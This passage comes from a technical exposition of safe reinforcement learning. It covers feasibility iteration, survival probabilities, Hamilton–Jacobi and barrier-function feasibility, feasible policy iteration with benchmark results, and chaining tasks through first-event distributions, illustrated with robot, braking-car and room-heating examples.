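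The mixed policy is also the best, by a narrow margin. If a steady robot moves slowly for one step and then returns to the mixed policy, its chance drops from 0.9574 to 0.9564, because the slow step carries a small risk and cannot finish the job.

Larger problems need a procedure that finds the best policy without trying them all. In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, Ringstrom and Schrater call theirs feasibility iteration. It is a form of value iteration, the standard method for solving Bellman equations. The program sets $\kappa$ to 0 in every state, puts these values into the right-hand side of the equation to get new ones, and repeats until the values stop changing. For the robot, the first rounds give:

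| Round | κ from steady | κ from edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.344 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.460 | 0.291 |

After $n$ rounds, the value of a state is the highest probability of finishing safely within $n$ steps. Each round shrinks the distance to the final answer by about 19%, and after 50 rounds the value for steady is within 0.0001 of 45/47.

The values converge because they never decrease and never exceed 1. Convergence is not guaranteed from all starting values between 0 and 1, although Ringstrom and Schrater state that it is. For example, if two states lead to each other at every step, with no goal and no danger, and one starts at 0 and the other at 1, they exchange these values forever. Starting from zero, as Ringstrom and Schrater do, avoids this problem and also the spurious solutions mentioned earlier, which matter more in practice.

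### A false guarantee

We add a third action, "wait", which the robot can take only when steady and which always keeps it steady. Waiting neither finishes the job nor puts the robot in danger, so the true values remain 45/47 and 40/47. But the right-hand side of the equation for steady now has an additional option, whose value is $\kappa(\text{steady})$ itself.

As a result, $\kappa(\text{steady}) = 1$ and $\kappa(\text{edge}) = 8/9$ also solve the equation. With these values, moving fast is worth $0.2 + 0.8\,(0.9 + 0.1 \times 8/9) \approx 0.991$ and waiting is worth 1, so the maximum is 1, which equals $\kappa(\text{steady})$. Any value of $\kappa(\text{steady})$ from 45/47 to 1 also works, as long as $\kappa(\text{edge}) = \frac{8}{9}\,\kappa(\text{steady})$.

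A program that starts from 1 everywhere ends up at the largest of these solutions. According to its values, the robot is certain to finish and waiting is the best action, so the robot waits forever and finishes with probability 0. This happens because, after $n$ rounds from a start at 1, a state's value is the highest probability that the robot has finished or is still free of violations after $n$ steps. A job that stays in progress forever therefore counts as a success. With a start from 0, only finished jobs count, and the values stop at 45/47.

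Tkachev and colleagues prove that, even in systems with continuous states, the probability of reaching a goal set while staying in a safe set until then is the least non-negative solution of the equation. A proposed $\kappa$ that satisfies the equation may therefore still be wrong, although a non-negative solution is never lower than the true probability.

In an earlier paper, *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) avoid the problem by assuming that every policy eventually reaches the target or leaves the safe set. They study tasks such as an investor trying to reach a target level of wealth before falling below a minimum. Under their assumption, they prove that a fixed rule, which assigns a single action to each state and never changes, attains the highest probability of success. An action like "wait" breaks this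 assumption.

They also borrow two terms from the theory of gambling to describe the trap. A policy is "thrifty" if its actions preserve the best attainable probability of success, and "equalizing" if it eventually turns that probability into actual successes. An optimal policy must be both. Waiting forever is thrifty, because after every wait the robot could still finish with probability 45/47, but it is not equalizing.

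### Survival needs the opposite start

For survival over an endless horizon, the time index drops out in the same way:

$$V^{*}(s) = \mathbf{1}_K(s)\, \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{*}(s').$$

Here $V = 0$ everywhere is always a solution, so a program that starts from 0 stays there, even if the robot can survive forever by waiting. The calculation has to start from 1 in every state of $K$. After $n$ rounds it gives the highest probability of surviving $n$ steps, and with finitely many states and actions these values fall towards the true infinite-horizon probability. If the robot can wait, they converge to 1 from steady and 8/9 from the edge, and if it can't, they fall to 0 from both.

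The survival probability is the greatest solution of its equation that does not exceed 1. This is because the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is the least non-negative solution of its own equation, and subtracting from 1 turns the least solution into the greatest.

The starting values also determine the direction of the error if the program stops too soon. An unfinished calculation of $\kappa$ understates the chance of success, while an unfinished calculation of endless survival overstates the chance of survival, sometimes by a lot. For the robot that cannot wait, the computed probability of surviving for ever is still 0.897 after 100 rounds, when the true value is 0. A designer who needs a guarantee can therefore use an early value of $\kappa$ as a cautious estimate, but an early value of $V$ gives only the probability of surviving that many steps.

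### Breaking ties by completion time

Starting from zero gives the right values but not always the right action. Once $\kappa(\text{steady})$ has reached 45/47, moving fast and waiting are both worth 45/47, because a robot that waits once can still move fast afterwards. A program that breaks this tie at random when it computes a policy might pick "wait", and a robot that follows that fixed policy never finishes.

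Ringstrom and Schrater resolve ties by time. Let $\eta^{+}(t \mid s')$ be the probability that the agent, starting from $s'$, first completes the goal after exactly $t$ further steps, with no violation before or at that point. Among the actions that attain the highest $\kappa$, their policy takes the one that minimises

$$f_2(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a) \sum_{t} (t+1)\, \eta^{+}(t \mid s').$$

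The added 1 counts the step the agent is about to take. For the robot in steady, moving fast scores about 3.99 and waiting once before moving fast scores about 4.95, so the rule rejects waiting. The score would be a poor way to compare actions in general because only successful runs contribute to the sum, so an action that rarely succeeds would get a low score. The comparison is fair between tied actions because they have the same total probability of success. Dividing the score by 45/47 gives the average delay before the finishing step on successful runs, which is 4.2 steps if the robot moves fast and 5.2 if it waits first.

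Their pseudocode tracks the expected number of steps until the attempt ends, in success or failure, instead of the whole distribution of completion times. This takes less computation but can give a different answer. If two actions have the same $\kappa$ and succeed equally quickly, the pseudocode selects the one whose failures come sooner.

### Keeping two rooms warm

The survival recursion is also practical for a system with continuous states and some realistic faults. Abate and colleagues applied it to their example of two rooms, only one of which can be heated at a time. Both rooms must stay between 17.5 and 22 °C while it is 6 °C outside. The controller acts every 10 minutes over a 10-hour horizon, or 60 steps. The state consists of the two temperatures and the heating mode, which is "room 1", "room 2" or "off".

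In one step, the heater adds about 0.8 °C to the first room or 0.93 °C to the second. A room at 20 °C loses about 0.23 °C to the outside in the same time, so heating one room at a time is enough on average. Random disturbances with a standard deviation of about 0.24 °C per step and an unreliable switch make the task harder. A command to change mode works with probability 0.8, has no effect with probability 0.1, and with probability 0.1 puts the system into the third mode instead of the requested one.

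The recursion gives the safest policy and, for each pair of starting temperatures, the probability of keeping both rooms in range for the full 10 hours. Abate and colleagues plot the maximal probabilistic safe sets at nine levels from 0.5 to 0.97, for a system that starts with the heating off. The sets shrink as the required level rises and are lopsided because the cold outside lowers both temperatures. The sets for the other two modes look similar. In simulated runs under the safest policy, most temperatures moved towards the middle of the range, and the runs that left it had started near its boundary.

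The safest policy changed noticeably only in the last few of the 60 steps, as with the robot that can hurry just before its deadline. Using the first step's policy throughout is therefore nearly as safe as using a separate policy for each step, and the controller has to store one table of actions instead of 60.

### The cost of more state variables

A computer cannot store a survival probability for every possible temperature, so it uses a grid, which grows quickly with the number of rooms. Abate and colleagues do not report their grid spacing. With a spacing of 0.1 °C, for example, each room has 46 grid temperatures from 17.5 to 22 °C. Two rooms and three modes then give $46^2 \times 3 = 6{,}348$ safe states. Three rooms and four modes give about 389,000, and ten rooms with eleven modes give about $5 \times 10^{17}$.

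The amount of computation grows even faster. At each step, the program averages over the possible next states for every combination of state and action. If any state can lead to any other, the number of multiplications is roughly the number of steps times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Going from two rooms to three multiplies that number by about 5,000. Lengthening the horizon has a much smaller effect, since doubling the number of steps only doubles the work.

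Additional requirements, like additional rooms, can increase the number of states. Abate and colleagues suggest limiting how often the heating switches by adding a counter to the state and treating too high a count as unsafe. A limit of 20 switches would multiply the number of states by 21, since the counter can take any value from 0 to 20.

The equation for $\kappa$ has the same difficulty. Ringstrom and Schrater use the example of a honey badger that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend without dying of thirst. Its state combines its position on a map, its hydration level and three yes-or-no facts about the task. With ten hydration levels, each position would appear in $10 \times 2^3 = 80$ states. Ringstrom and Schrater consider the direct calculation impractical when there are many such variables, so they break the problem into smaller ones that they can solve separately. When a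 problem is harder to divide this way, designers may have to settle for a bound on the probability, or for an estimate from data if they also lack a model of the system.

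## Signed feasibility functions for systems without randomness

Some machines respond predictably enough to be modelled without randomness. A policy then produces exactly one run from each starting state, so the probability of surviving for ever is either 1 or 0. The sign of a signed feasibility function $F$ distinguishes these two cases. The system can satisfy the constraint for ever from state $s$ if $F(s) \le 0$, and cannot if $F(s) > 0$. Unlike $\kappa$, which is a probability, $F$ can take any real value, and lower values are better.

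Take the braking car again, this time with stronger brakes. A car that travels at speed $v$ and can slow by at most $a$ needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop. At a distance $d$ from a wall, its feasibility function is

$$F(d, v) = \frac{v^2}{2a} - d.$$

At 20 metres per second, with maximum braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. From 30 metres away, $F$ is −5 and the car can stop with 5 metres to spare. From 20 metres away, $F$ is 5, so a crash is unavoidable even though the car is still in the safe set $K$.

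### Feasible now and feasible for ever

A controller that obeys its constraint at every step can still end up in such a state. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to a difference between the real constraint, which covers every future step, and the constraint used in planning. A planning program can rarely check infinitely many steps, so it uses a substitute, such as "no collision within the next two steps".

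They call a state initially feasible if some policy satisfies the substitute constraint from there. A state is endlessly feasible if, in addition, every policy that keeps satisfying the substitute constraint leads only to initially feasible states. The definition has to cover every such policy because the planner chooses among them by reward and could pick any of them.

Suppose the car's planner works in half-second steps. From 20 metres per second, full braking covers 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 metres in successive steps. A car 20 metres from the wall passes a two-step check because full braking would leave it 11 and then 4 metres away. One step later it is 11 metres away at 16 metres per second, and even full braking would take it 1 metre past the wall within two steps, so the planner has no permitted action left.

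The two-step check can also lead to an avoidable crash. A car 30 metres away can stop in time if it brakes at once, but the check allows it to coast for one step, which leaves it 20 metres away at full speed, too late to stop. The state at 30 metres is therefore initially feasible but not endlessly feasible. A six-step check prevents this for speeds up to 20 metres per second, because it is long enough to rule out any coasting that would make a later stop impossible. In simulations of a similar car, Yang and colleagues found that a two-step check led to crashes that earlier braking would have prevented. As they lengthened the check, the initially feasible region shrank and the region where the controller stayed safe grew, until the two nearly coincided at ten steps.

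The largest feasible region is the union of the endlessly feasible regions under all substitute constraints. Yang and colleagues prove that it equals the feasible region defined earlier, which for the car contains the states with $d \ge v^2/(2a)$. An ideal substitute makes all three regions equal, so a short check now shows whether a state is endlessly feasible. A feasibility function can provide this check. It can be constructed either by combining all future constraints into a single number or by finding a set of states that the system never has to leave.

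### Gathering the future into one number

Let $c(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and let $s'$ be the next state under the policy. Yang and colleagues describe three functions that summarise the whole run from $s$.

| Function | Definition | Recursion | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted violation count | $\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t)$ | $F(s) = c(s) + \gamma F(s')$ | Steps in violation, with later ones counting less |
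| Hamilton–Jacobi function | $\max_t h(s_t)$ | $F(s) = \max\{h(s), F(s')\}$ | The worst constraint value on the run |
| Constraint decay function | $\gamma^{N}$ | $F(s) = c(s) + (1-c(s))\,\gamma F(s')$ | Closeness of the first violation, which is $N$ steps away |

In the decay function, $N$ is the number of steps to the first violation, not the horizon. The Hamilton–Jacobi function is named after the differential equation it satisfies in continuous time. For the best policy, each recursion uses the smallest $F(s')$ that any action can achieve.

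The next table gives the values for the car at 20 metres per second under full braking, with half-second steps, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $h = -d$. In this simple model the car passes through the wall and stays beyond it, so every step after the crash counts as a violation.

| Distance from wall | Violation count | Hamilton–Jacobi | Constraint decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 9 | 17 | 0.9 |
| 20 m | 7.29 | 5 | 0.729 |
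| 24 m | 5.90 | 1 | 0.590 |
| 25 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 m | 0 | −5 | 0 |

For any policy in any system without randomness, all three functions mark the same region. The violation count is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is 0 only if every term is 0. The maximum is at or below 0 only if every value is. The decay function is positive for any finite $N$ and equals 0 only if no violation ever occurs.

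Hamilton–Jacobi and decay values can rank states differently. A car travelling at 4 metres per second, half a metre from the wall, will overshoot by half a metre during the next step. Its Hamilton–Jacobi value is 0.5 and its decay value is 0.9. The fast car at 20 metres has a Hamilton–Jacobi value of 5 and a decay value of 0.729. The fast car is worse under the Hamilton–Jacobi function because its crash is more severe, while the slow car is worse under the decay function because its crash comes sooner.

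The violation count and the decay function are 0 everywhere inside the feasible region, so they do not distinguish a car with 5 metres to spare from one with 500. The Hamilton–Jacobi function does, if $h$ measures a distance or something similar. The other two need only a yes-or-no signal for each step, which is often all a dataset contains.

The violation count is also the link to the standard CMDP, since it is the discounted cost of a run in which each violating step costs 1. If the limit on expected cost is zero, the CMDP constraint forbids every violation from every possible starting state, because nonnegative costs can average zero only if they are all zero. Any limit above zero allows the trade-offs between states described earlier.

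For the violation count and the decay function, repeated use of the recursion leads to the right answer from any starting values. The plain Hamilton–Jacobi recursion lacks this property. If $h$ never exceeds 50, for instance, $F = 100$ in every state satisfies it. Yang and colleagues therefore use a discounted version from earlier work,

$$F(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s), F(s')\},$$

which has a single solution. That solution approaches the true function as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but a low $\gamma$ can move the boundary: for the doomed car at 24 metres, the discounted value is about −4 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.45 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

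### Control barrier functions

The other construction starts from a control-invariant set, in which every state has an action that keeps the next state in the set. If the set lies inside $K$, a controller that stays in it never violates the constraint.

A control barrier function $B$ describes such a set as the states with $B(s) \le 0$. It has to satisfy two conditions. $B$ must be positive wherever the constraint is violated, and from every state some action must lead to a next state with

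$$B(s') \le B(s) - \alpha(B(s)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $|\alpha(z)| \le |z|$. With $\alpha(z) = 0.1z$, for example, the condition becomes $B(s') \le 0.9\,B(s)$. A car with $B = -5$ must then have $B \le -4.5$ after the next step, so it may use up at most a tenth of its margin.

The designer chooses a barrier function, whereas the other three functions summarise what happens under a particular policy. Its values limit how fast the system may approach the boundary but have no other fixed meaning. The recursion does not produce a barrier function automatically, which is a drawback in complicated systems. A valid barrier function's set always lies within the largest feasible region but may be much smaller.

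Yang and colleagues tried $B = k v^2 - d$ on a simulated car that could brake at 10 metres per second squared. With $k = 0.05$, $B$ equals the Hamilton–Jacobi function and requires a distance of 20 metres for a car travelling at 20 metres per second. With $k = 0.5$, it requires 200 metres at the same speed, so the controller treats many safe states as infeasible.

Identical functions can still lead to different control rules. From 30 metres, the car with brakes of 8 metres per second squared can keep $F \le 0$ after the next half-second by braking at 3.8 metres per second squared. The barrier condition with $\alpha(z) = 0.1z$ requires 7.6, nearly full braking. This extra caution is a disadvantage if the model is exact, but it gives the controller more room to correct for errors in the model. In the simulations, the controller with the barrier condition also began to brake well before the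 boundary, and earlier than the one with the Hamilton–Jacobi condition.

In a second simulation, a unicycle had to pass a round obstacle. The Hamilton–Jacobi function had no simple formula in this case, so Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate it together with the policy. The learned feasible region was much larger than the one given by their hand-designed barrier function. Some runs that began outside the barrier's region still avoided the obstacle, which confirmed that the barrier was too strict.

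### Feasible policy iteration

All of these functions can help to improve a policy as well as to judge it. Yang and colleagues developed a method for this in their earlier *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the value function of the current policy, as in an ordinary MDP.
2. Compute the policy's feasibility function, which gives its feasible region.
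3. Change the policy. Outside the region, choose the action that leads to the lowest $F$. Inside it, choose the action with the highest value among those that keep the next state in the region.

Suppose the car's first policy always brakes at 4 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second it needs 50 metres to stop, so a car 30 metres from the wall is outside its feasible region. There the third step selects full braking, which slows the car to about 9 metres per second after 20 metres. The old policy can stop from that speed in the remaining 10 metres, so the car is now inside the old region, where the reward determines its actions. If the reward penalises hard braking, the car finishes the stop at 4 metres per second squared. With very short time steps, this round reduces the stopping distance from 50 metres to 25, the smallest possible.

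The feasible region never shrinks from one round to the next. A run that starts in the old region stays there, because the new policy may only choose actions that keep it there. Yang and colleagues also prove that the value function never decreases within the region, and that after $k$ rounds the largest gap between $F$ and its best possible value is at most $\gamma^k$ times the original gap. Lagrangian methods, the usual alternative, add the violations to the objective with an adjustable weight. They offer no such guarantee for intermediate policies, and their safety often oscillates during training.

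These proofs apply to systems with finitely many states and actions, no randomness and exact calculations. For larger problems, Yang and colleagues use neural networks to approximate the decay function, the value function and the policy. Because their network never outputs exactly 0, they treat states with values below 0.1 as feasible. With their discount factor of 0.99, this threshold accepts any state whose first violation is at least 230 steps away. The threshold is harmless for a car that can stop in 25 steps, but not for a system whose failures develop slowly.

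They tested the method on four grid worlds, four classic control tasks and four robot navigation tasks. In the grid worlds it quickly reached zero violations and the best possible return, because it ruled out an action as soon as the feasibility function marked it as infeasible. The Lagrangian version had to wait for its weight to grow large enough. For the control tasks, they started episodes from a grid of feasible states and counted the percentage of episodes with a violation:

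| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft actor-critic, Lagrangian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Soft actor-critic, handmade barrier | 4.2 | 0 | 8.7 | 31.1 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 4.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Proximal policy optimisation, Lagrangian | 2.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 100 |
| Planner that ignores the constraint | 20.8 | 43.5 | 17.4 | 100 |

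Soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimisation are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and constrained policy optimisation limits the cost at every update. Feasible policy iteration achieved its safety without a large loss of return, scoring between −0.25 and −0.01 on a scale where a near-optimal planner scores 0 and a random policy scores −1. On the robot navigation tasks, which have many more state variables, violations were close to zero but did not disappear.

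### Learned functions in 2026

The usual way to compute a Hamilton–Jacobi function is to divide the state space into a grid. In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) put the practical limit of this method at about six state variables. Learned approximations can handle far more, and the survey includes one with 112.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCAL, a method that learns such a function from recorded runs alone, so the agent does not have to risk violations while it trains. FOCAL trains the policy towards higher reward on recorded steps whose state it estimates to be feasible, and towards a lower worst violation on the others. In both cases it penalises actions that differ much from the recorded ones, because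 the data contain little evidence about the consequences of unfamiliar actions. When the trained policy runs, it generates several candidate actions, discards those with a Hamilton–Jacobi value above zero and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, it takes the candidate with the lowest Hamilton–Jacobi value.

The recorded data contain a cost for each step but no distance to a hazard, so Keswani and colleagues set $h$ to −1 on steps without a cost and 25 on steps with one. This discards the main advantage of the Hamilton–Jacobi function, which is that it measures the remaining margin. Without randomness, the discounted recursion then gives exactly $26\gamma^N - 1$, which is the constraint decay function on a different scale.

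They compared FOCAL with seven baselines on 26 tasks from three collections of simulated robots and vehicles. FISOR, the strongest baseline on safety, combines a Hamilton–Jacobi function with a diffusion policy. A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action through many small corrections. The table gives the average return and cost for each collection. Returns are relative to the lowest and highest in the data, and a cost of 1 is the permitted limit.

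| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks): return / cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks): return / cost | MetaDrive (9 tasks): return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 |
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
| Imitation of all the data | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 |

FOCAL and FISOR stayed within the cost limit on every task, while each of the other six baselines exceeded it on some. FOCAL got higher rewards than FISOR on the two robot collections. On the MetaDrive driving tasks, its reward was about the same as FISOR's, but its cost was almost three times as high. FOCAL was also much faster because it generates an action in one pass. It took 1.43 seconds to run 1,000 steps of a walking task, and FISOR took about 18 seconds.

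Staying within the limit is a weaker result than the theory might suggest, because the limit applies to the average cost per episode. For the driving tasks the limit is 5, and FOCAL averaged 3.5. A true feasibility function marks the states from which the system can avoid every violation, but the benchmark measures how well a policy trained with an estimate of that function meets a constraint on average cost.

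Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, improve the Lagrangian approach instead. The weight on violations works like a price, and a single price for all states tends to be too high in open space and too low near hazards. They train a network that gives each state its own price $\lambda(s)$. Earlier price networks became unstable because an adjustment for one state also changed the prices of its neighbours, often wrongly. Zhang and colleagues first calculate what the new price should be,

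$$\max\{\lambda(s) + \rho F(s),\, 0\},$$

and then train the network to match it. Here $F$ is the discounted violation count and $\rho$ sets the size of the adjustment. They also add a penalty on the square of the violation, which acts at once while the prices catch up.

The violation count is never negative, so under the strict constraint $F \le 0$ a Lagrange multiplier could rise but never fall. Zhang and colleagues relax the constraint to $F \le 0.1$ to avoid excessive caution. With their discount factor of 0.99, this allows a single violation 230 or more steps ahead.

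On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each, their method had the best overall combination of return and cost among eight methods. They present the comparison as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The learned prices make physical sense, because they rise with the robot's speed in the area around an obstacle, where a faster robot can no longer stop in time. Feasible policy iteration, one of the baselines, was so cautious that its return suffered on the harder tasks, where a robot has to press buttons among hazards.

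### Errors at the boundary

A controller can rely on $F \le 0$ only if the states that satisfy it form a control-invariant set. They do if $F$ is exact. Yang and colleagues warn that they may not if $F$ is learned, because limited data, imperfect training and limited network size introduce errors. From a state with $F$ below zero, every available action may then lead to a state with $F$ above zero.

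Even a formula can fail in this way. In the braking simulation by Yang and colleagues, the car holds its speed during each 0.1-second step and slows down only at the end of the step. Full braking at 10 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second takes 21 metres in the simulation, while the formula $v^2/(2a)$ gives 20. A car that starts 20.5 metres from the wall has $F = -0.5$ but still crashes. Under full braking, $F$ rises by 0.05 at every step, although it should stay constant. The same error affects the barrier function with $k = 0.05$, and Yang and colleagues state that they chose its $\alpha$ by experiment without checking that the barrier condition could always hold.

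A designer who knows the size of the error can add a margin. In this example, requiring $F \le -1$ is enough for a car that starts at 20 metres per second or less. A neural network's error is much harder to bound because it may be small in most states but large in a few that the training data barely covered. Low violation rates in tests are evidence that such errors are rare in the tested states, but do not prove that the region is invariant.

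### Disturbances with and without a bound

The Hamilton–Jacobi approach can also handle disturbances of known maximum size. It tests whether the controller can still avoid a violation when the disturbance always takes its most harmful value. If the car's brakes deliver 8 metres per second squared, give or take 1, the worst case is 7, and the car needs 28.6 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so a start at 30 metres remains feasible. If the brakes can vary by 2, the car needs 33.3 metres and the same start is infeasible. Ganai and colleagues note that planning for the worst case can make a controller excessively conservative.

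The method fails when the noise is unbounded. If the braking error follows a normal distribution, it can be arbitrarily large, so the worst case includes brakes that do nothing. Every state in which the car is moving is then infeasible, even at walking pace a kilometre from the wall. The yes-or-no test failed in the same way for the robot on the platform.

Designers sometimes cut off the noise at three standard deviations and treat that as the maximum. A normally distributed error exceeds this limit with a probability of about 0.27% at each step. Over 25 braking steps with independent errors, the chance of at least one larger error is about 6.5%, so the assumption behind the guarantee fails in roughly one stop out of 15. Most of those stops would still end safely, but one cannot tell how many from the sign of $F$. Stochastic barrier certificates also use a level function, but they use it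 to bound the probability of a violation.

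## Predicting when tasks end and chaining them

κ adds up the probabilities of all the ways to finish a task safely, so it doesn't show where or when the task will end. Knowing κ for each task is therefore not enough to plan for a delivery robot that has to fetch a parcel, take it upstairs and return to its charger. The robot's chance of getting upstairs depends on where it picked up the parcel, and the time it has already spent determines whether the battery will last until it gets back.

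*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* represents this information with a first-event distribution η, which can be summed to get κ.

### Recording where and when an attempt ends

Let $\eta^{+}(y,t \mid s)$ be the probability that an attempt starting in state $s$ ends in success, in state $y$, after $t$ steps. Let $\eta^{-}(y,t \mid s)$ be the same for failure. At $t=0$ the attempt ends at once, so the end state can only be $s$ itself:

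$$\eta^{+}(s,0 \mid s) = f_1(s,\pi(s)), \qquad \eta^{-}(s,0 \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1 - f_c(s,\pi(s)) & \text{if } \kappa(s) > 0,\\ 1 & \text{if } \kappa(s) = 0. \end{cases}$$

The lower case covers dead ends, the states from which the goal is out of reach, where an attempt stops and counts as a failure. From any other state, an attempt that ends after $t$ steps must continue now and then end $t-1$ steps after the next state:

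$$\eta^{\pm}(y,t \mid s) = f_2(s,\pi(s)) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, \eta^{\pm}(y,t-1 \mid s') \qquad (t \ge 1).$$

The robot that pushes a cart over a ramp moves fast when steady and slow at the edge. Each fast step from the steady state finishes the job with probability 0.2. All its successes happen in the steady state and all its failures in the fallen state, so the table only has to include the elapsed time.

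| Steps elapsed | Success, from steady | Success, from edge | Fall, from steady | Fall, from edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.131 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.094 | 0.106 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| All times | 0.957 | 0.851 | 0.043 | 0.149 |

The running totals of the success columns are the values that feasibility iteration gave round by round. Summing over every place and time gives

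$$\kappa(s) = \sum_{y}\sum_{t} \eta^{+}(y,t \mid s), \qquad 1-\kappa(s) = \sum_{y}\sum_{t} \eta^{-}(y,t \mid s).$$

The formula for $1-\kappa$ assumes that every attempt eventually ends, as it does under the policy that feasibility iteration selects.

Because $\eta^{-}$ records places, a designer can often use it afterwards to tell falls from harmless dead ends. But the record stops at the dead end, so if the robot slides onto a ledge it cannot leave and later falls off, $\eta^{-}$ includes the ledge but not the fall.

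Ringstrom and Schrater call the sum $\eta = \eta^{+} + \eta^{-}$ a state-time option kernel. An option is a policy and a rule for when to stop following it. The kernel's entries add up to 1 from every starting state, like the probabilities of a single transition, so a planner can treat a task as one long step. If nothing else in the problem changes with time, the planner can sum over $t$ and store only the probability of each end state.

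### Joining two tasks

Suppose the robot starts task B where and when it finishes task A. The probability that both succeed, with B ending in state $y$ after a total of $T$ steps, is

$$\eta^{+}_{AB}(y,T \mid s) = \sum_{x}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \eta^{+}_{A}(x,t \mid s)\; \eta^{+}_{B}(y,T-t \mid x).$$

The sum covers every place $x$ and time $t$ at which A could end. This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation, the usual rule for joining two stretches of a Markov process. Ringstrom and Schrater write it for the whole kernel, including failures. The probability that both tasks succeed should use only the success parts. Otherwise, a robot that reached a dead end in task A could start B from there and be counted as having completed the plan.

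Now let the robot push two carts over the ramp, one after the other, starting from steady. The fast step that finishes the first job also moves the robot, to steady with probability 0.9 and to the edge with probability 0.1, so the plan needs one ordinary transition between the jobs. For each job, κ is 0.957 from steady and 0.851 from the edge. The chance of finishing the second job once the first is done is therefore $0.9 \times 0.957 + 0.1 \times 0.851 \approx 0.947$, and the joint probability is about 0.907. Multiplying the two κ values from steady gives 0.917, which is too high because it leaves out the transition.

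The error is small here because the robot usually ends up steady. Suppose instead that a robot fetching a parcel ends at the front door with probability 0.5, at the back door with probability 0.4, and fails otherwise. It can return safely from the front door with probability 0.95 but from the back door with probability 0.2. Multiplying the κ for fetching by the κ for returning from the front door gives $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$. The true probability of fetching the parcel and returning safely is $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.555$.

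Maximising κ for each task separately can also produce a worse overall plan. A policy that always aims for the front door might fetch the parcel with probability only 0.8 but complete the round trip with probability 0.76. Ringstrom and Schrater account for this by making each useful place a separate goal, with its own policy and kernel, and then searching over sequences of goals.

The idea of jumping from the start of a task to its end is older. *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models* (Silver and Ciosek, 2012) generalised the Bellman equation so that a planner could build models of long tasks from models of shorter ones. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues) joins subtasks through defined interfaces and splits a required overall success probability into a requirement for each subtask. Under such a scheme, multiplying the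 subtasks' success probabilities does not overstate the joint probability if each one holds from every state in which the previous subtask may end. For the two carts, using the lower κ of 0.851 gives a conservative guaranteed joint probability of $0.957 \times 0.851 \approx 0.815$.

### Will the battery last?

Running out of a resource such as battery charge or hydration can end a plan even if every movement goes well. Let $R(z,t)$ be the probability that a resource at level $z$ lasts at least $t$ steps. This is the survival probability from earlier sections, applied to the resource alone, with its usable levels as the safe set. The same backward recursion computes it from the resource's transition probabilities.

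Consider a task that always succeeds if the battery lasts. It takes 12 steps with probability 0.7 and 20 steps with probability 0.3. The battery lasts 12 steps with probability 0.98 and 20 steps with probability 0.60. The joint probability of success is

$$0.7 \times 0.98 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.866.$$

The mean task duration, 14.4 steps, is not enough to work out how often the task will outlast the battery. If a different battery always lasted exactly 15 steps, the task would outlast it in 30% of runs, even though the mean duration is less than 15 steps.

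Timing matters even more over several tasks. Two such tasks in a row take 24 steps with probability 0.49, 32 with probability 0.42, and 40 with probability 0.09. The planner has to compare these totals with the battery's survival function. Squaring 0.866 is correct only if the battery is as full at the start of the second task as at the start of the first.

With several resources, the probability that all of them last $t$ steps is the product

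$$R_1(z_1,t) \times R_2(z_2,t) \times \cdots \times R_n(z_n,t),$$

provided that they run down independently. If two resources each last with probability 0.9, the product is 0.81. But if the same cold spell is the only thing that exhausts either of them, both last with probability 0.9. If each runs out only in weather that spares the other, the figure is 0.8. The battery calculation also assumes that the task's duration is independent of the battery's drain. A headwind that slows the robot and makes its motor work harder would break this assumption, because the battery would be weakest on the longest runs.

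### When the large problem splits into small ones

Ringstrom and Schrater prove a decomposition theorem that extends this method from one battery to many variables. In plain words, it requires the following:

- Position and each other variable have their own transition probabilities. They affect one another only through specified links, as when drinking at a lake raises hydration.
- Until the task ends, the policy has the same effect on the other variables wherever the agent goes, for example by making it thirstier at a constant rate. Those variables also leave the rules of movement unchanged. The planner enforces this by treating any place with a different effect as forbidden, unless it is the goal.
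- Completing the goal depends only on position and action.
- The probability of avoiding every violation is a product of separate factors, one for each variable.

If no resource can run out within $t$ steps, the kernel for the whole system is then

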